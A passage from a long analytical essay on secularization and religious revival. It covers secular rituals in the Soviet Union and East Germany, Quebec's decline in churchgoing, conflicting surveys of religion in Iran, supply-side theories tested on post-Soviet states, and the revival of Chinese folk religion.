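| Jugendweihe | yes | yes | by the 1970s | by the 1960s | yes | survives |
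| Naming ceremony | yes | yes | mostly | no | partly | mostly lapsed |
| Revolution Day, 7 November | no | yes | no | yes | no | no longer a public holiday in Russia |
| Lenin cult | no | no | no | no | copied from saints | faded, though the body remains on show |

Secular rituals seem to have lasted best where they had no strong religious rival. They were weakest as replacements for christenings and religious funerals, where families most wanted a priest. Other explanations fit less well. Revolution Day was a day off, but Russia abolished the holiday in 2005. Family involvement doesn't explain why secular weddings did better than secular namings and funerals, since all three are family events. Older roots weren't necessary either, because Victory Day lasted without them.

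A ritual's survival also depended on its doctrine, mainly on whether people could ignore it. The Jugendweihe began with plenty of ideology and survived because families could drop it and still have a party, presents and a sense of growing up. Lenin ceremonies had nothing left once Lenin was removed. Victory Day kept its message, which most Russians still accept.

Binns drew his conclusions while the Soviet Union still existed, which matters because it is easy to find a pattern after the fact with so few cases. He thought a secular rite could replace a religious one that had already become mostly social, if the facilities were as attractive as the church's and there was some compulsion. He named weddings and youth ceremonies as the clearest cases, and both have survived in some form. But the Jugendweihe continued after it stopped being compulsory, so compulsion seems to have mattered more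 for establishing a rite than for keeping it.

Once a generation has gone through a ceremony, parents can pass it on themselves. Nine in ten East German teenagers took part in the Jugendweihe in 1970, and many of them had teenagers of their own in the 1990s. Estonia's camps reached only about half of each age group in 1976, and Binns heard a few years later that they were losing popularity while confirmations were rising again. The Estonian ceremony also had no pre-Soviet history.

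### Did the rites only confuse people?

Froese argues that ceremonies modelled on religion "simply confused the population", and that many people took atheism for a new faith. The women who crossed themselves at Lenin's tomb fit this description, but most of the evidence on weddings and youth ceremonies suggests that participants understood quite well what they were being offered. Binns describes Soviet couples as making a token acknowledgement of ideology in exchange for a pleasant occasion, and East German teenagers skipped the political classes and came for the celebration.

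His broader point, that the rites did not make people believe in communism, is much stronger. Soviet officials themselves complained of indifference. Zubovich notes that Russians still prefer civil weddings and still visit monuments on the day, but does not suggest that they are honouring Marxism. Russian law also encourages civil weddings, because a church ceremony alone does not make a couple legally married.

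A secular rite can replace a religious one without converting the people who take part. In eastern Germany the Jugendweihe replaced confirmation in family life, and confirmation has not regained its former role. Since 1998 the churches have created at least 36 ceremonies for teenagers with no religion, according to Handke's *Religiöse Jugendfeiern »zwischen Kirche und anderer Welt«*. They offer these alongside confirmation, as alternatives to the Jugendweihe.

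## Secularization that no state ordered: Quebec, Western Europe and Iran

Most Catholics in Quebec, Canada's French-speaking province, stopped going to Mass within about two generations. Nobody banned worship, taught atheism in the schools or punished people for attending. Quebec therefore helps show how far religion can decline without the pressure that East Germany applied.

### The Quiet Revolution

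Until 1960 the Catholic Church in Quebec did much of the work of a government. It ran most of the province's schools and hospitals, according to Faith Today's *Secularization in la Belle Province* (2017), and it set French Canadians apart from their mainly Protestant neighbours. As in Poland, religion and nationality supported each other. The historian Lucia Ferretti, quoted in La Révolution tranquille's *The Decline of the Catholic Religion*, called the Church the principal organizer of society.

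The Liberal government elected in 1960 began a decade of reform that Quebecers call the Quiet Revolution. The province introduced public hospital insurance in 1961, created its first education ministry in almost ninety years in 1964, and brought hospitals and social services into a public network in the early 1970s. It negotiated many of these changes with the bishops. Most state schools stayed officially Catholic until the late 1990s, and pupils could take Catholic religion classes until 2008.

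Quebec took over the Church's institutions without campaigning against its beliefs. This still affected how religion was passed on, because lay teachers and nurses gradually replaced the priests and nuns children had met every day.

Estimates of churchgoing come from several sources. Christianity Today's *Quebec’s Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (1984) gives figures that the bishops sent to the Pope. Bibby and Archambault (2008), in *La religion à la carte au Québec*, use postal surveys that the sociologist Reginald Bibby ran every five years from 1975. Cornelissen, in *Religiosity in Canada and its evolution from 1985 to 2019*, uses Statistics Canada's General Social Survey.

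| Period | Attendance | Group and frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | up to 88% | Catholics, weekly | Faith Today |
| 1960 | 60% | Catholics, "regularly" | Christianity Today |
| Mid-1960s | over 80% | Quebecers, regularly | Bibby and Archambault |
| 1975 | 42% | adults, at least monthly | Bibby and Archambault |
| 1984 | 25% | Catholics, "regularly" | Christianity Today |
| 1985 | 39% | adults, at least monthly | Bibby and Archambault |
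| 1985 | 48% | aged 15 and over, at least monthly | Cornelissen |
| 2005 | 22% | adults, at least monthly | Bibby and Archambault |
| 2017–2019 | 14% | aged 15 and over, at least monthly | Cornelissen |

Weekly attendance in Quebec has clearly fallen, but it is uncertain how high it was to begin with. The bishops may have used parish counts, which usually give lower figures than surveys, as they do in Poland. Bibby's 2005 figure is based on only 378 Quebecers, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Weekly attendance is now around 4 per cent, according to The Christian Century's *How Quebec went from one of the most religious societies*.

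Who appears to have left depends on the starting point. In 1975, 59 per cent of Quebec Catholics born before 1946 still attended at least monthly. If more than 80 per cent of Quebecers had attended in the mid-1960s, many of these people must have stopped as adults. If the bishops' 60 per cent is closer to the truth, the older generation's attendance had hardly changed and most of those who left were young.

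The evidence is better after 1975. Catholic baby boomers, born from 1946 to 1965, began adult life less observant than their parents and then became even less observant. Between 1975 and 2005 their attendance fell from 31 to 12 per cent, while attendance among Catholics born before 1946 fell only from 59 to 53 per cent.

Bibby predicted that monthly attendance among Quebec Catholics would drop to about 15 per cent by 2025 as the older generation died. It was already 14 per cent in 2017–2019, according to Statistics Canada's survey. The two surveys differ, but the decline was evidently at least as fast as he predicted.

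Catholic identity lasted much longer. In the census, 88 per cent of Quebecers called themselves Catholic in 1961 and 83 per cent did in 2001. The share then fell to about 75 per cent in 2011 and 54 per cent in 2021, according to the Jesuit magazine America (2022).

Quebec's church closures also came late, mostly after decades of falling attendance, whereas Soviet closures prevented people from attending. A heritage group counted 2,751 places of worship of all denominations in 2003, and about 965 of them have since been closed, sold or converted to other uses, according to Global News' *Loss of government funding, secularism putting many Quebec churches ‘on the brink’*. One in Alma is now a hotel, ice cream shop and event space.

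### Bill 21 and the later secularism laws

Most Quebecers had stopped attending Mass long before the province began debating secularism laws, so these laws cannot have caused the decline. The debates are about two decades old, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebecers have strongest opinions against public prayer, Leger poll suggests* (2025). Bill 21, passed in 2019, bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work.

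The decline in Catholic practice more plausibly led to the ban than resulted from it. Few Catholics wear religious clothing to work, so the ban mainly affects Muslims, Sikhs and Jews and makes little difference to a majority that has stopped practising. The Catholic Register's *In secular Quebec, Catholic voices see opportunity in PQ minority* describes near-universal support for a secular Quebec among the main parties in the October 2026 election.

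### Attendance, then importance, then identity

In Quebec, churches emptied decades before people stopped calling themselves Catholic, and this sequence is common. Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, extended Voas's model of the secular transition by proposing that each generation drops the most demanding parts of religion first. Weekly worship goes first because it takes time and effort, then religion becomes less important in private life. Identity lasts longest because it takes little effort to keep.

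The study compared adults under 40 with older adults in Pew surveys from 111 countries and territories between 2008 and 2023. It scored how secular each country is by combining the shares of people who attend services weekly, call religion very important and have a religious identity. If the sequence is right, age gaps should appear mainly in attendance in the most religious countries, in all three measures in the middle, and mainly in identity in the most secular ones.

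Hackett (2025), who co-authored the study, gives examples in *How religion declines around the world*. In Senegal, 78 per cent of older adults attend services weekly, 14 points more than among younger adults, yet nearly everyone in both groups is Muslim and calls religion very important. In Denmark, few people of any age attend, but 79 per cent of older adults belong to a religion, 26 points more than among younger adults.

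The study fitted each measure with the same kind of S-shaped curve that Voas used, but replaced year of birth with a country's secularity score. Among younger adults, attendance fell to half 0.38 units earlier on that score than importance did, and importance 0.96 units earlier than identity. Religion thus becomes less important to people soon after they stop attending, but they keep identifying with it for much longer.

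Part of this order is almost guaranteed. People who worship weekly nearly always identify with a religion, so attendance can hardly exceed identity. The step from attendance to importance is more informative because it is not guaranteed in this way. The study also uses its secularity score to explain three measures that are themselves part of the score. The results held up when Stolz and colleagues measured religiosity in other ways and when they used a separate set of surveys from 58 countries.

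A larger assumption is that today's religious countries will follow the path of today's secular ones. The study tested this by tracking 17 countries for up to forty years, and estimated that the whole transition takes about 250 years. South Africa became more religious, which the model does not predict, and the model fit the data on religious identity poorly. The historical evidence is better for Europe, where attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century and religious identity began to fall only in the 1960s. Traditionally Muslim countries show only the first two steps so far.

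Russia, Georgia and other post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities do not fit this pattern, because their young people are about as religious as their elders, and sometimes more so. Mainly Catholic or Protestant countries such as Poland and Czechia fit it fairly well. The study suggests that a nationalist revival after suppression hides the longer decline in the Orthodox and Muslim countries, but this explanation is post hoc.

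Quebec's generations can be checked against the sequence by adding up categories in Cornelissen's figures for 2017–2019.

| Born | Attend at least monthly | Call their beliefs important | Have a religious affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1959 | 18% | 60% | 93% |
| 1960–1979 | 11% | 47% | 88% |
| 1980–1999 | 8% | 32% | 70% |

The gap in affiliation is 5 points between the first two generations and 18 between the last two. The gap in attendance shrinks from 7 points to 3 because attendance was already low. Quebec seems to be moving from the middle of the sequence towards its end.

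Secularization is further along in France. The French polling company Ifop (2025) reports that 25 per cent of baptised Catholics went to Mass every Sunday in 1961, 5 per cent in 2012 and 2 per cent in 2025. Including those who go "as often as possible", the figures are 38, 7 and 6 per cent. On this wider measure, churchgoing has almost stopped falling since 2012 because so few people still go.

Families account for much of the change. Voas and Crockett estimated in 2005 that two religious parents in Britain had about an even chance of passing on their religion, and one religious parent about half that chance. Parents with no religion nearly always passed on their lack of religion. People also become less observant during their lives. Among Canadians born in the 1960s, monthly attendance at religious services fell from 32 per cent in 1985 to 16 per cent in 2019.

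### Why chosen decline leaves few hidden believers

Unlike some Soviet citizens, Quebecers who stopped attending Mass had no reason to hide any faith they still had. Those who still believed could tell a pollster and go back the next Sunday, so no change in the law could have brought large numbers of hidden believers into the open.

Many did keep some belief. The bishops' report came with a survey of 1,263 Catholic high school students, of whom 92 per cent believed in God and 18 per cent attended church regularly. Attendance went on falling, even though many infrequent attenders seemed open to returning. In 2005 Bibby asked Quebec Catholics who attended less than monthly whether they would become more involved if they were sure it would benefit them or their families, and 63 per cent answered yes or perhaps. The wording assumed the benefit, which encouraged people to say yes.

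Belief without practice is also hard to hand on. Stolz and colleagues draw on the idea of credibility-enhancing displays, acts demanding enough to show children that adults mean what they say. A Soviet grandmother who prayed at some risk to her family gave a much stronger display than a Quebec mother who sent her son to catechism but stayed at home on Sunday. Persecution may therefore have made the few remaining teachers more convincing, while freedom allowed belief to fade for lack of example.

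Stolz has argued that the decline of religion leaves no unmet need. He told Anguelova in an interview that people now turn to medicine for illness, to physics for questions about the universe and to the welfare state for security. Quebec fits this argument well, since the province took over hospitals and welfare just as church attendance collapsed, but it does not prove it, because television, contraception and higher education spread in the same years.

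Kuran's model may still apply to Quebec before 1960. A teacher or nurse whose employer was a religious order had good reason to be seen at Mass, so part of the high attendance of the 1950s was probably conformity. If so, the Quiet Revolution revealed hidden indifference, much as the end of Soviet rule revealed some hidden belief. Nobody surveyed private doubt at the time, so the size of this effect is unknown.

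### Is there a revival among the young?

Claims that young adults are returning to church have multiplied since 2025. The best known came from the Bible Society, a Christian charity, which said in *The Quiet Revival* (2025) that monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales had risen from 4 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2024. The polling company YouGov collected the data from its online panel, which people choose to join.

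The British Social Attitudes survey, which draws addresses at random, found no such rise. Random selection matters because panel members earn small rewards for completing surveys, and some click through without reading. Suppose 4 per cent of young adults attend at least monthly, but a tenth of the sample answers at random and half of that tenth tick a box saying they do. The survey would report 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50, or 8.6 per cent. Careless answers can thus more than double a figure this low. When Pew Research Center asked an American opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 per cent of adults under 30 said yes.

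Some signs of renewal do not depend on surveys. French dioceses baptised more than 10,000 adults at Easter 2025, a sharp rise on the year before, but the annual number of infant baptisms in France has fallen by far more than that since the turn of the century. In The Catholic Register's *Quebec Church shows signs of rebound*, Cardinal Gérald Lacroix describes new life in the Quebec church over the past two years. His impression may be accurate for the parishes he visits. But where only 2 or 3 per cent attend, even a modest influx looks dramatic, and a small group of committed converts can fill a few churches without changing the national trend.

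### Iran's conflicting surveys

Iran's government has imposed religious rule since the 1979 revolution. Clerics hold the highest offices, the law requires women to cover their hair, and leaving Islam can carry the death penalty. Surveys of Iranians' religion give very different results.

| Survey | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAAN, 2020 | about 50,000 people online, some nine in ten of them in Iran | 32% Shia, 5% Sunni, 22% no religion, 9% atheist, 8% Zoroastrian; 78% believe in God |
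| World Values Survey, 2020 | about 1,500 people face to face | about 96% Muslim |
| Culture ministry, 2023 (leaked in 2024) | nearly 16,000 people across the provinces | 73% for separating religion from the state, up from 31% in 2015; 85% say society has become less religious |

GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, spread its questionnaire through social media and weighted the answers to match the literate adult population. BBC Persian published the ministry's survey, which the government had not meant to release.

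Question wording explains some of the gap between the two surveys. The World Values Survey asks which religion a person belongs to, and most people in Iran are Muslim by birth and official registration. GAMAAN asked people to choose the label closest to their own beliefs and offered options such as "spiritual" and "none". An Iranian who fasts for a day or two to please her mother could honestly answer the two surveys differently.

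In GAMAAN's survey, 8 per cent identified as Zoroastrian, which would be several million adults. Iran has only some tens of thousands of members of this ancient Persian religion, so most people who chose the label were probably expressing pride in pre-Islamic Iran or rejecting the state's religion.

Fear affects the face-to-face survey most, because a stranger at the door is asking about something that can bring prosecution. The 96 per cent figure is therefore close to a maximum, like the Orthodox share in Putin's Russia. GAMAAN's respondents were anonymous, but people who click on a survey shared by Iranians abroad and on opposition-minded channels are likely to be more secular than other Iranians. Weighting by age, education or past vote cannot fully correct for that. The British example shows that a large opt-in sample can be badly wrong, though in Iran the error would more likely exaggerate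 irreligion.

If GAMAAN's figure of 37 per cent Muslim is right for the three-quarters of adults who are easiest to reach online, and 95 per cent of the others are Muslim, the national share would be 0.75 × 37 + 0.25 × 95, or about 52 per cent. Nearly half of those who told the World Values Survey that they were Muslim would then have been concealing their views or naming the religion of their birth. The true share is higher if GAMAAN's sample also under-represents Muslims among internet users, as it probably does. The two surveys leave a very wide range for the Muslim share, and no weighting can narrow it safely.

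The ministry's survey is the most informative of the three because its respondents had reason to give the government the answer it wanted. Since 73 per cent still preferred to separate religion from the state, the true share is unlikely to be much lower. But devout Muslims can also support separation, and some of Iran's senior clerics have opposed clerical government.

### Backlash and its rivals

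Backlash occurs when imposing an identity strengthens the one it targets or leads people to reject the imposed one. In Iran, the proposed mechanism is that, because clerics govern, people blame religion as well as the government for inflation, corruption and police arrests of women over their headscarves. Some who would otherwise have stayed quietly religious then stop calling themselves Muslim, because the word has come to suggest support for the state.

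In the sequence that Stolz and colleagues describe, people give up religious identity last because keeping it demands almost nothing of them. Among GAMAAN's respondents, by contrast, belief in God was twice as common as identifying as Shia or Sunni. Iranians may be less willing to keep a religious identity because it associates them with an unpopular government. However, the same pattern would appear if GAMAAN had mainly reached the government's opponents.

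Religious decline in Iran can also be explained without a backlash against clerical rule. Iran has become mostly urban, women attend university in large numbers, and families have far fewer children than in the 1980s. Similar changes accompanied religious decline in Quebec, where no clerics served in the cabinet. *Religious Life Under Theocracy* (Kazemipur and Rezaei 2003) compared surveys from 1975 and 2001 and found that Iranians' beliefs had stayed strong while organized practice had weakened, which is also how an ordinary secular transition would begin.

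The speed of the change helps to distinguish these explanations. In the ministry's surveys, support for separating religion from the state rose from 31 to 73 per cent in eight years. Suppose that deaths and new adults had replaced a fifth of the adult population in that time, that everyone who died opposed separation and that everyone who came of age favoured it. Support would have reached only 51 per cent. The other 22 points must come from adults who changed their minds or became more willing to speak. Anger at the government can shift opinion this quickly, but education and city life work too slowly.

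The speed of change in Iran shows only that politics affected people's views on a political question. Private belief may be declining at the usual slow pace. Proper evidence of a backlash would require comparing Iran with a similar country whose clerics never took power, and no country is similar enough.

Events since 2022 have made new surveys in Iran harder to trust. Mass protests broke out that September after Mahsa Amini, whom police had arrested over her headscarf, died in custody. Since then Iran has fought Israel, the United States has attacked it, and its security forces killed large numbers of protesters in January 2026. A foreign attack can draw people to their religion as a symbol of the nation, and a massacre can make them more afraid to answer questions.

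### What remained once the pressure changed

We can compare imposed atheism, imposed piety and free choice by looking at which religious beliefs and practices people kept when the pressure on them changed.

| Case | Pressure and how it changed | Identity afterwards | Practice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | state atheism, ended around 1990 | Orthodox share rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008 | low |
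| East Germany | state atheism, ended in 1989–90 | most people still have no religion | low |
| Quebec | Church control of schools and hospitals, ended in the 1960s | Catholic share fell from 88% in 1961 to 54% in 2021 | fell from very high to 14% monthly |
| Iran | state Islam, still law but unevenly enforced after 2022 | disputed | many city women stopped covering their hair |

Religious identity marked nationality in Russia but not in East Germany, and of the two countries it recovered only in Russia. Religious practice recovered little in either, and it collapsed in Quebec even though the state had not suppressed it there. Regular worship seems to need constant support from family, neighbours and institutions, which neither the end of a ban nor complete freedom provides.

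The loosening of headscarf enforcement in Iran is the closest thing to a direct test of imposed piety. After the protests, enforcement slackened in the larger cities, and within months many women went out bareheaded, so quickly that they must already have been reluctant to wear the headscarf. But the headscarf is a single practice, and some of the women who took it off are religious, so the change doesn't show how many Iranians would still pray or fast if nobody required it.

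Francisco Franco's government made Catholicism Spain's official religion and put the Church's teaching in every school. Churchgoing fell heavily after his death in 1975, but it was also falling in France and Quebec, whose governments had not imposed Catholicism. Imposing Catholicism evidently did not protect the Church from decline, though the comparison does not show that it made the decline worse.

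## Supply, demand and patronage in religious revival

Franco's government shielded the Catholic Church from competitors, which some American sociologists and economists would expect to weaken the Church. Their supply-side theory explains religious change by what religious organizations offer, while demand-side explanations start from how much people want religion.

### Churches as competing firms

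Rodney Stark, Laurence Iannaccone and Roger Finke developed the supply-side theory. *A Supply-Side Reinterpretation of the "Secularization" of Europe* (Stark and Iannaccone 1994) sets it out in seven propositions that treat churches as firms and believers as customers. Some people want a strict church and others a permissive one, and no church can be both. If the state leaves religion alone, many churches therefore appear to suit different kinds of believers, and more people take part. One church can monopolize a country only if the state holds back its rivals. Its clergy then have little reason to recruit, since the state supports them however few people come.

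Demand for religion varies little in this account. Müller (2011), in *Secularization, Individualization, or (Re)vitalization?*, describes the assumption that people have a latent need for religion, which a suitable offer brings out. Stark and Iannaccone's favourite example is Sweden, where only 2 per cent of people attended the state church in a given week. Twice as many attended other churches, although these had enrolled only a tenth of the population.

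The theory predicts that when repression ends, new churches will appear and participation will rise, most of all where the state regulates least. Stark and Iannaccone expected delays, because governments often go on favouring the old church, people distrust unfamiliar ones, and foreign missionaries win few converts until they have local friends. Allowing for delays makes the theory hard to refute, since a country without a revival may only need more time. Fenggang Yang later extended the theory to China's illegal and half-legal religious markets.

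Early tests looked impressive. In one, religious diversity accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation in weekly attendance between Western countries, although the analysis left out six mainly Catholic ones. Such tests usually measure diversity as 1 minus the sum of the squares of each group's share of believers, so a country with one church scores 0 and a country with four equal churches scores 0.75.

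In 2002, David Voas and two colleagues pointed out a flaw in this measure. Suppose a small church has 10 per cent of the residents in each of two towns, while a large church has 50 per cent in one town and 20 per cent in the other. The first town scores 0.28 for diversity and the second 0.44, so the less religious town looks more diverse even though its churches compete no harder. Different numbers can reverse the bias, so arithmetic alone can produce a positive or negative correlation between diversity and religious participation.

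### Atheism as a failed monopoly

Froese applies the theory to the Soviet state's own doctrine, scientific atheism. The state funded it, gave it control of the schools, and severely repressed competing churches, so he compares it to a lazy state church whose preachers never had to win anyone over.

Soviet lecturers on atheism were often bad at their work. Few of them knew much about religion or science, and serious scientists avoided the subject. Between 1957 and 1963 only three people defended doctoral dissertations on scientific atheism. When audiences asked why Soviet youth were so rough, the lecturers had no answer. A pamphlet called "Prayers or Tractor" presented the two as alternatives, but villagers fixed crosses to their tractors and priests held thanksgiving services when the machines arrived. Officials also advertised high-altitude flights as an assault on heaven. When one craft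 crashed and killed its crew of three, some believers saw it as divine punishment.

Poor preaching of atheism helps to explain why few Russians became convinced atheists. It does less to explain why so many stopped practising, since closed churches and career penalties could stop people without persuading them. East Germany's rulers also gave atheism a monopoly, and unbelief persisted after they lost power. A state monopoly can evidently leave a population without religion even if it produces few enthusiasts for atheism.

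### Fifteen successor states

*After Atheism* (Froese 2004) compared the fifteen countries that emerged from the Soviet Union. The share of people with a religious affiliation rose in all of them between 1970 and 1995, by 21 percentage points on average. Growth had a correlation of −0.19 with religious diversity and 0.11 with state regulation. Neither is distinguishable from zero, and both have the opposite sign to the theory's prediction that religion grows more where diversity is higher and regulation is lower. Most new members joined the old majority religions.

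Froese defends the theory by arguing that atheism was a competitor. Its collapse left millions without a religion, and the majority faiths could recruit them easily while governments restrained other groups. He left out Armenia as an outlier, then Lithuania, whose Catholic Church grew with little help from such restrictions. Across twelve remaining countries, the correlation between regulation and the majority religion's growth was 0.59. That result depends on which countries he includes. The figures in his tables, which run to 1995, give a correlation of only about 0.33 for all fifteen, a value that could easily arise by chance.

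The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Froese's regulation scores come from a survey published in 2000. Strict laws of the late 1990s cannot have caused growth that came before them. A growing majority church could instead have pressed the government for favourable laws, as Froese describes churches doing.

The membership figures are weak too. They come from the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, which draws on estimates that churches and religious workers compiled. Bremer (2011), reviewing Froese's later book *The Plot to Kill God*, calls its membership percentages "highly disputable" because the book gives no source for them.

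The Russian figures may also exaggerate the Orthodox revival. Froese's article on forced secularization puts the Orthodox at 28 per cent of Russians in 1970 and other Christians at 31 per cent, up from 11 per cent in 1900. He takes this as evidence that small Protestant groups and sects grew under communism. But the 31 per cent includes "crypto-Christians", who kept their faith secret, and many of them were probably Orthodox. If half of the 31 per cent were hidden Orthodox believers, the Orthodox share in 1970 was nearer 44 per cent, and the 23-point gain that Froese reports by 1995 shrinks to 7 or 8 points. The Orthodox and other Christians also add up to 59 per cent of Russians, while *After Atheism* gives only 49 per cent any religious affiliation that year, so some people were probably counted in both groups.

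### Poland and eastern Germany

Poland had one dominant church and some of the highest religiosity in Europe, although supply-side theory associates religious monopoly with apathy. Froese and Pfaff, in *Polish Catholicism*, attribute this devotion to the Church's conflict with the communist state, which made religion an expression of opposition. Once the conflict ended, the share of Poles who expressed confidence in the Church fell from 87.8 per cent in 1989 to 52.9 per cent in 1991.

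This explanation fits Poland, but if a hostile government counts as a competitor, Soviet persecution should have invigorated the Orthodox Church too. Froese answers that Catholic bishops belonged to an international hierarchy, while the Soviet state controlled Orthodox appointments. That is plausible, but it makes a church's independence the deciding factor and the number of its rivals much less important.

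Eastern Germany has the opposite problem, because people there could join any church after 1990 but most joined none. Froese and Pfaff returned to this case in *Explaining a Religious Anomaly* (2005). A supporter of the theory could reply that reunification imported West Germany's system, in which the state collects taxes for the main churches. On a six-point scale of state involvement that Stark and Iannaccone reproduce, West Germany scored three and the United States zero.

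That reply is harder to make about Estonia, which regulated religion the least of the fifteen Soviet successor states and was among the most religiously diverse. Yet in Müller's figures, 46 per cent of Estonians believed in God in both the mid-1990s and 2008, and monthly churchgoing stayed at 9 per cent.

### What could change demand

Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued in 2004 that people want religion more when they grow up without protection from poverty, illness and violence. Under their existential security theory, the lost jobs, savings and pensions of the 1990s would explain much of the post-communist revival. Müller followed 18 countries from the 1990s to 2008, and the table shows seven of them.

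| Country | Religious affiliation | Monthly attendance | Belief in God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 33% → 74% | 9% → 16% | 36% → 68% |
| Romania | 94% → 98% | 31% → 50% | 89% → 95% |
| Ukraine | 66% → 73% | 18% → 25% | 65% → 85% |
| Slovenia | 73% → 71% | 35% → 25% | 55% → 62% |
| Estonia | 13% → 23% | 9% → 9% | 46% → 46% |
| Czechia | 41% → 30% | 12% → 10% | 31% → 30% |
| East Germany | 35% → 25% | 6% → 5% | 33% → 19% |

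Religion generally gained more in countries with long economic trouble or war than in those that recovered quickly. Belief in God was also lower in richer countries, with a correlation of −0.70 between belief and income per head. But this is a comparison between countries, and Czechia and East Germany were already richer and more secular than most of the others in 1990. Church attendance had no significant link with income.

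Hardship cannot fully explain religious revival unless people respond to it years later. Albania was one of the poorest countries, and its state briefly collapsed in 1997. Yet religious affiliation there fell from 99 to 70 per cent and monthly attendance from 35 to 14 per cent, although many more Albanians described themselves as religious. In Russia, the Orthodox share of the population kept rising for years after the economy began to recover in 1999.

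The search for national identity explains which churches gained members better than the supply of missionaries does. By 1995 about 3,000 Western missionaries were working in the former Soviet Union, but the old national churches attracted most new adherents. In eastern Germany the same motive may have worked against religion, because people who resented a reunification led by the West could hold on to unbelief as part of being East German.

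Upbringing may shape the demand for religion. In Christianity Today (2009), the sociologist David Martin argued from the case of eastern Germany that culture and socialization matter more than any steady demand for religion. Müller's comparison of Poles and East Germans in 2000 supports him. Poles who were indifferent about God's existence went to church about 23 times a year, while East Germans who believed in a personal God went 13 times. The surrounding culture apparently affected churchgoing more than private belief did. Müller concludes that a dominant culture, religious or secular, reinforces itself and becomes hard to reverse.

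### Tests by regulation and age

Müller also tested the supply-side theory directly by comparing seven measures of diversity and state involvement with four measures of religiosity. Only one of the 28 correlations was significant even at the lenient 10 per cent level, and it linked greater diversity to lower attendance. Chance alone would produce about three. But with 18 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so Müller could have missed a moderate effect.

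If upbringing under communism permanently reduced demand for religion, the generations it raised should be less religious than older people. If insecurity raised demand, the young adults of the 1990s should be more religious than their parents. Across 11 countries in 2000, Müller found that age correlated only weakly (0.04 to 0.11) with five measures of traditional religion, with older people slightly more religious.

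These averages may hide real differences. A simple correlation with age can miss a pattern like Russia's in 1991, when the middle-aged believed least, and pooling countries can cancel out opposite trends. Upbringing or insecurity may therefore still have had an effect, despite the weak correlations.

Müller's figures end in 2008, when growth was slowing in places. Russia's Orthodox share had levelled off by then, and Barro and his co-authors found that the small rises in churchgoing in the 1990s often reversed in the 2000s. Froese had forecast that favoured churches would eventually lose their fervour and that freer countries would become more religious. The loss of fervour remains possible, but Estonia's flat figures give little support to the forecast about freer countries.

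### Patronage and political power

Governments and wealthy patrons can also revive a tradition by paying for it. Iyigun, Rubin and Seror (2021), in *A Theory of Cultural Revivals*, add such funding to Bisin and Verdier's model of family teaching. In their model, elites who cannot simply block changes that threaten them can fund schools and other public goods that benefit families who share their culture. Those parents then have more reason to pass the culture on. As the group grows, its elites gain political weight and control more of the next generation's spending.

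In the model, *q*₀ is the present share of traditional families, *q*₁ their share in the next generation, and *g*₀ the share of present spending that goes to traditional goods. Each group's chance of teaching its children successfully is:

- traditional families: (1 − *q*₀)(*η**g*₀ + (*η* + *φ*₁)*q*₁)
- other families: *q*₀(*η*(1 − *g*₀) + (*η* + *φ*₂)(1 − *q*₁))

Here *η* is how much people value the goods for their own sake, and *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are how productive the goods make each group. As in Bisin and Verdier's formula, the traditional share changes by *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) times the difference between the two chances. *q*₁ appears inside the formulas because parents foresee that a larger group will receive more spending later.

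Suppose that half of families are traditional, *η* is 0.25, *φ*₁ is 0.3 and *φ*₂ is 0.5, so the traditional culture is less productive. If the elites split spending evenly, the traditional share falls to 48.5 per cent in a generation. If they put nine-tenths into traditional goods, it rises to 51.5 per cent. They will spend that large a share on traditional goods only if they care enough about the future and their group is already large enough.

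The model's own cases are the American South after the Civil War, where white elites funded segregated schools, and Turkey, where followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen built schools from the 1960s. *Cultural Revivals*, a Broadstreet blog post by one of the three economists, acknowledges that other explanations of the southern case are also convincing.

Russia partly fits the model. The state has returned many confiscated churches, and a 2010 law let religious organizations claim religious buildings that the state still owned. Since 2012, schools have offered lessons in Orthodox culture as one option in a compulsory course. Both policies make an Orthodox upbringing easier and more useful. But the Russian state, unlike the model's elites, can also restrict competitors directly.

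In 1997 Russia restricted the broad freedom that a 1990 law had given religious groups, after the Orthodox Church complained that foreign Protestants treated the country as pagan. The new law acknowledged Orthodoxy's special role in Russian history and generally required a group to prove fifteen years' presence in a locality before it received full legal rights. *After Atheism* cites the sociologist Sergei Filatov, who thought the law too repressive to work as written and expected officials to use it to intimidate minority churches and extract bribes.

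The law cannot have started the revival, since the Orthodox gains in Froese's figures came before 1995. Family teaching is also too slow to explain the revival. In the example above, it moves the traditional share by less than two points in a generation, whereas Orthodox identification in Russia more than doubled in 17 years. Patronage more plausibly helped the Church keep its gains, by giving it buildings and lessons for the children of people who had recently begun to call themselves Orthodox.

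Patronage can also reduce support for a church. The sociologist Detlef Pollack told Religion Watch that churches tend to lose favour as they tie themselves to political power, and gave Poland in the early 1990s as an example. In Müller's figures, trust in the church fell from 84 to 64 per cent in Poland between 1990 and 2008, but rose from 65 to 69 per cent in Russia. Most Russians, unlike many Poles, had never valued their church for opposing the government.

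## The return of temples and folk religion in China

Villagers in China rebuilt temples to their local gods after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, with much less help than the Russian state gave the Orthodox by returning churches and passing laws in their favour. The villagers raised much of the money themselves, and the law still classed many temple practices as superstition.

Chinese folk religion has no founder, creed or membership roll. People make offerings to their ancestors and to gods who may be dead generals, healers or dragons. They also consult spirit mediums, fortune-tellers and masters of feng shui, the art of placing graves and buildings well. People born in a village inherit its temple and the duties that come with it, as Fan and Chen explain in *Resurgence of Indigenous Religion in China*. The state recognizes five religions (Buddhism, Daoism, Islam, Catholicism and Protestantism),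 but not folk religion.

### What the campaigns destroyed

The campaign against folk religion began before Communist rule. In the 1920s the Republic's government started tearing down shrines to folk gods, though local officials only partly carried out the policy, according to Pew Research Center's *Confucianism, Taoism and Chinese folk religions*.

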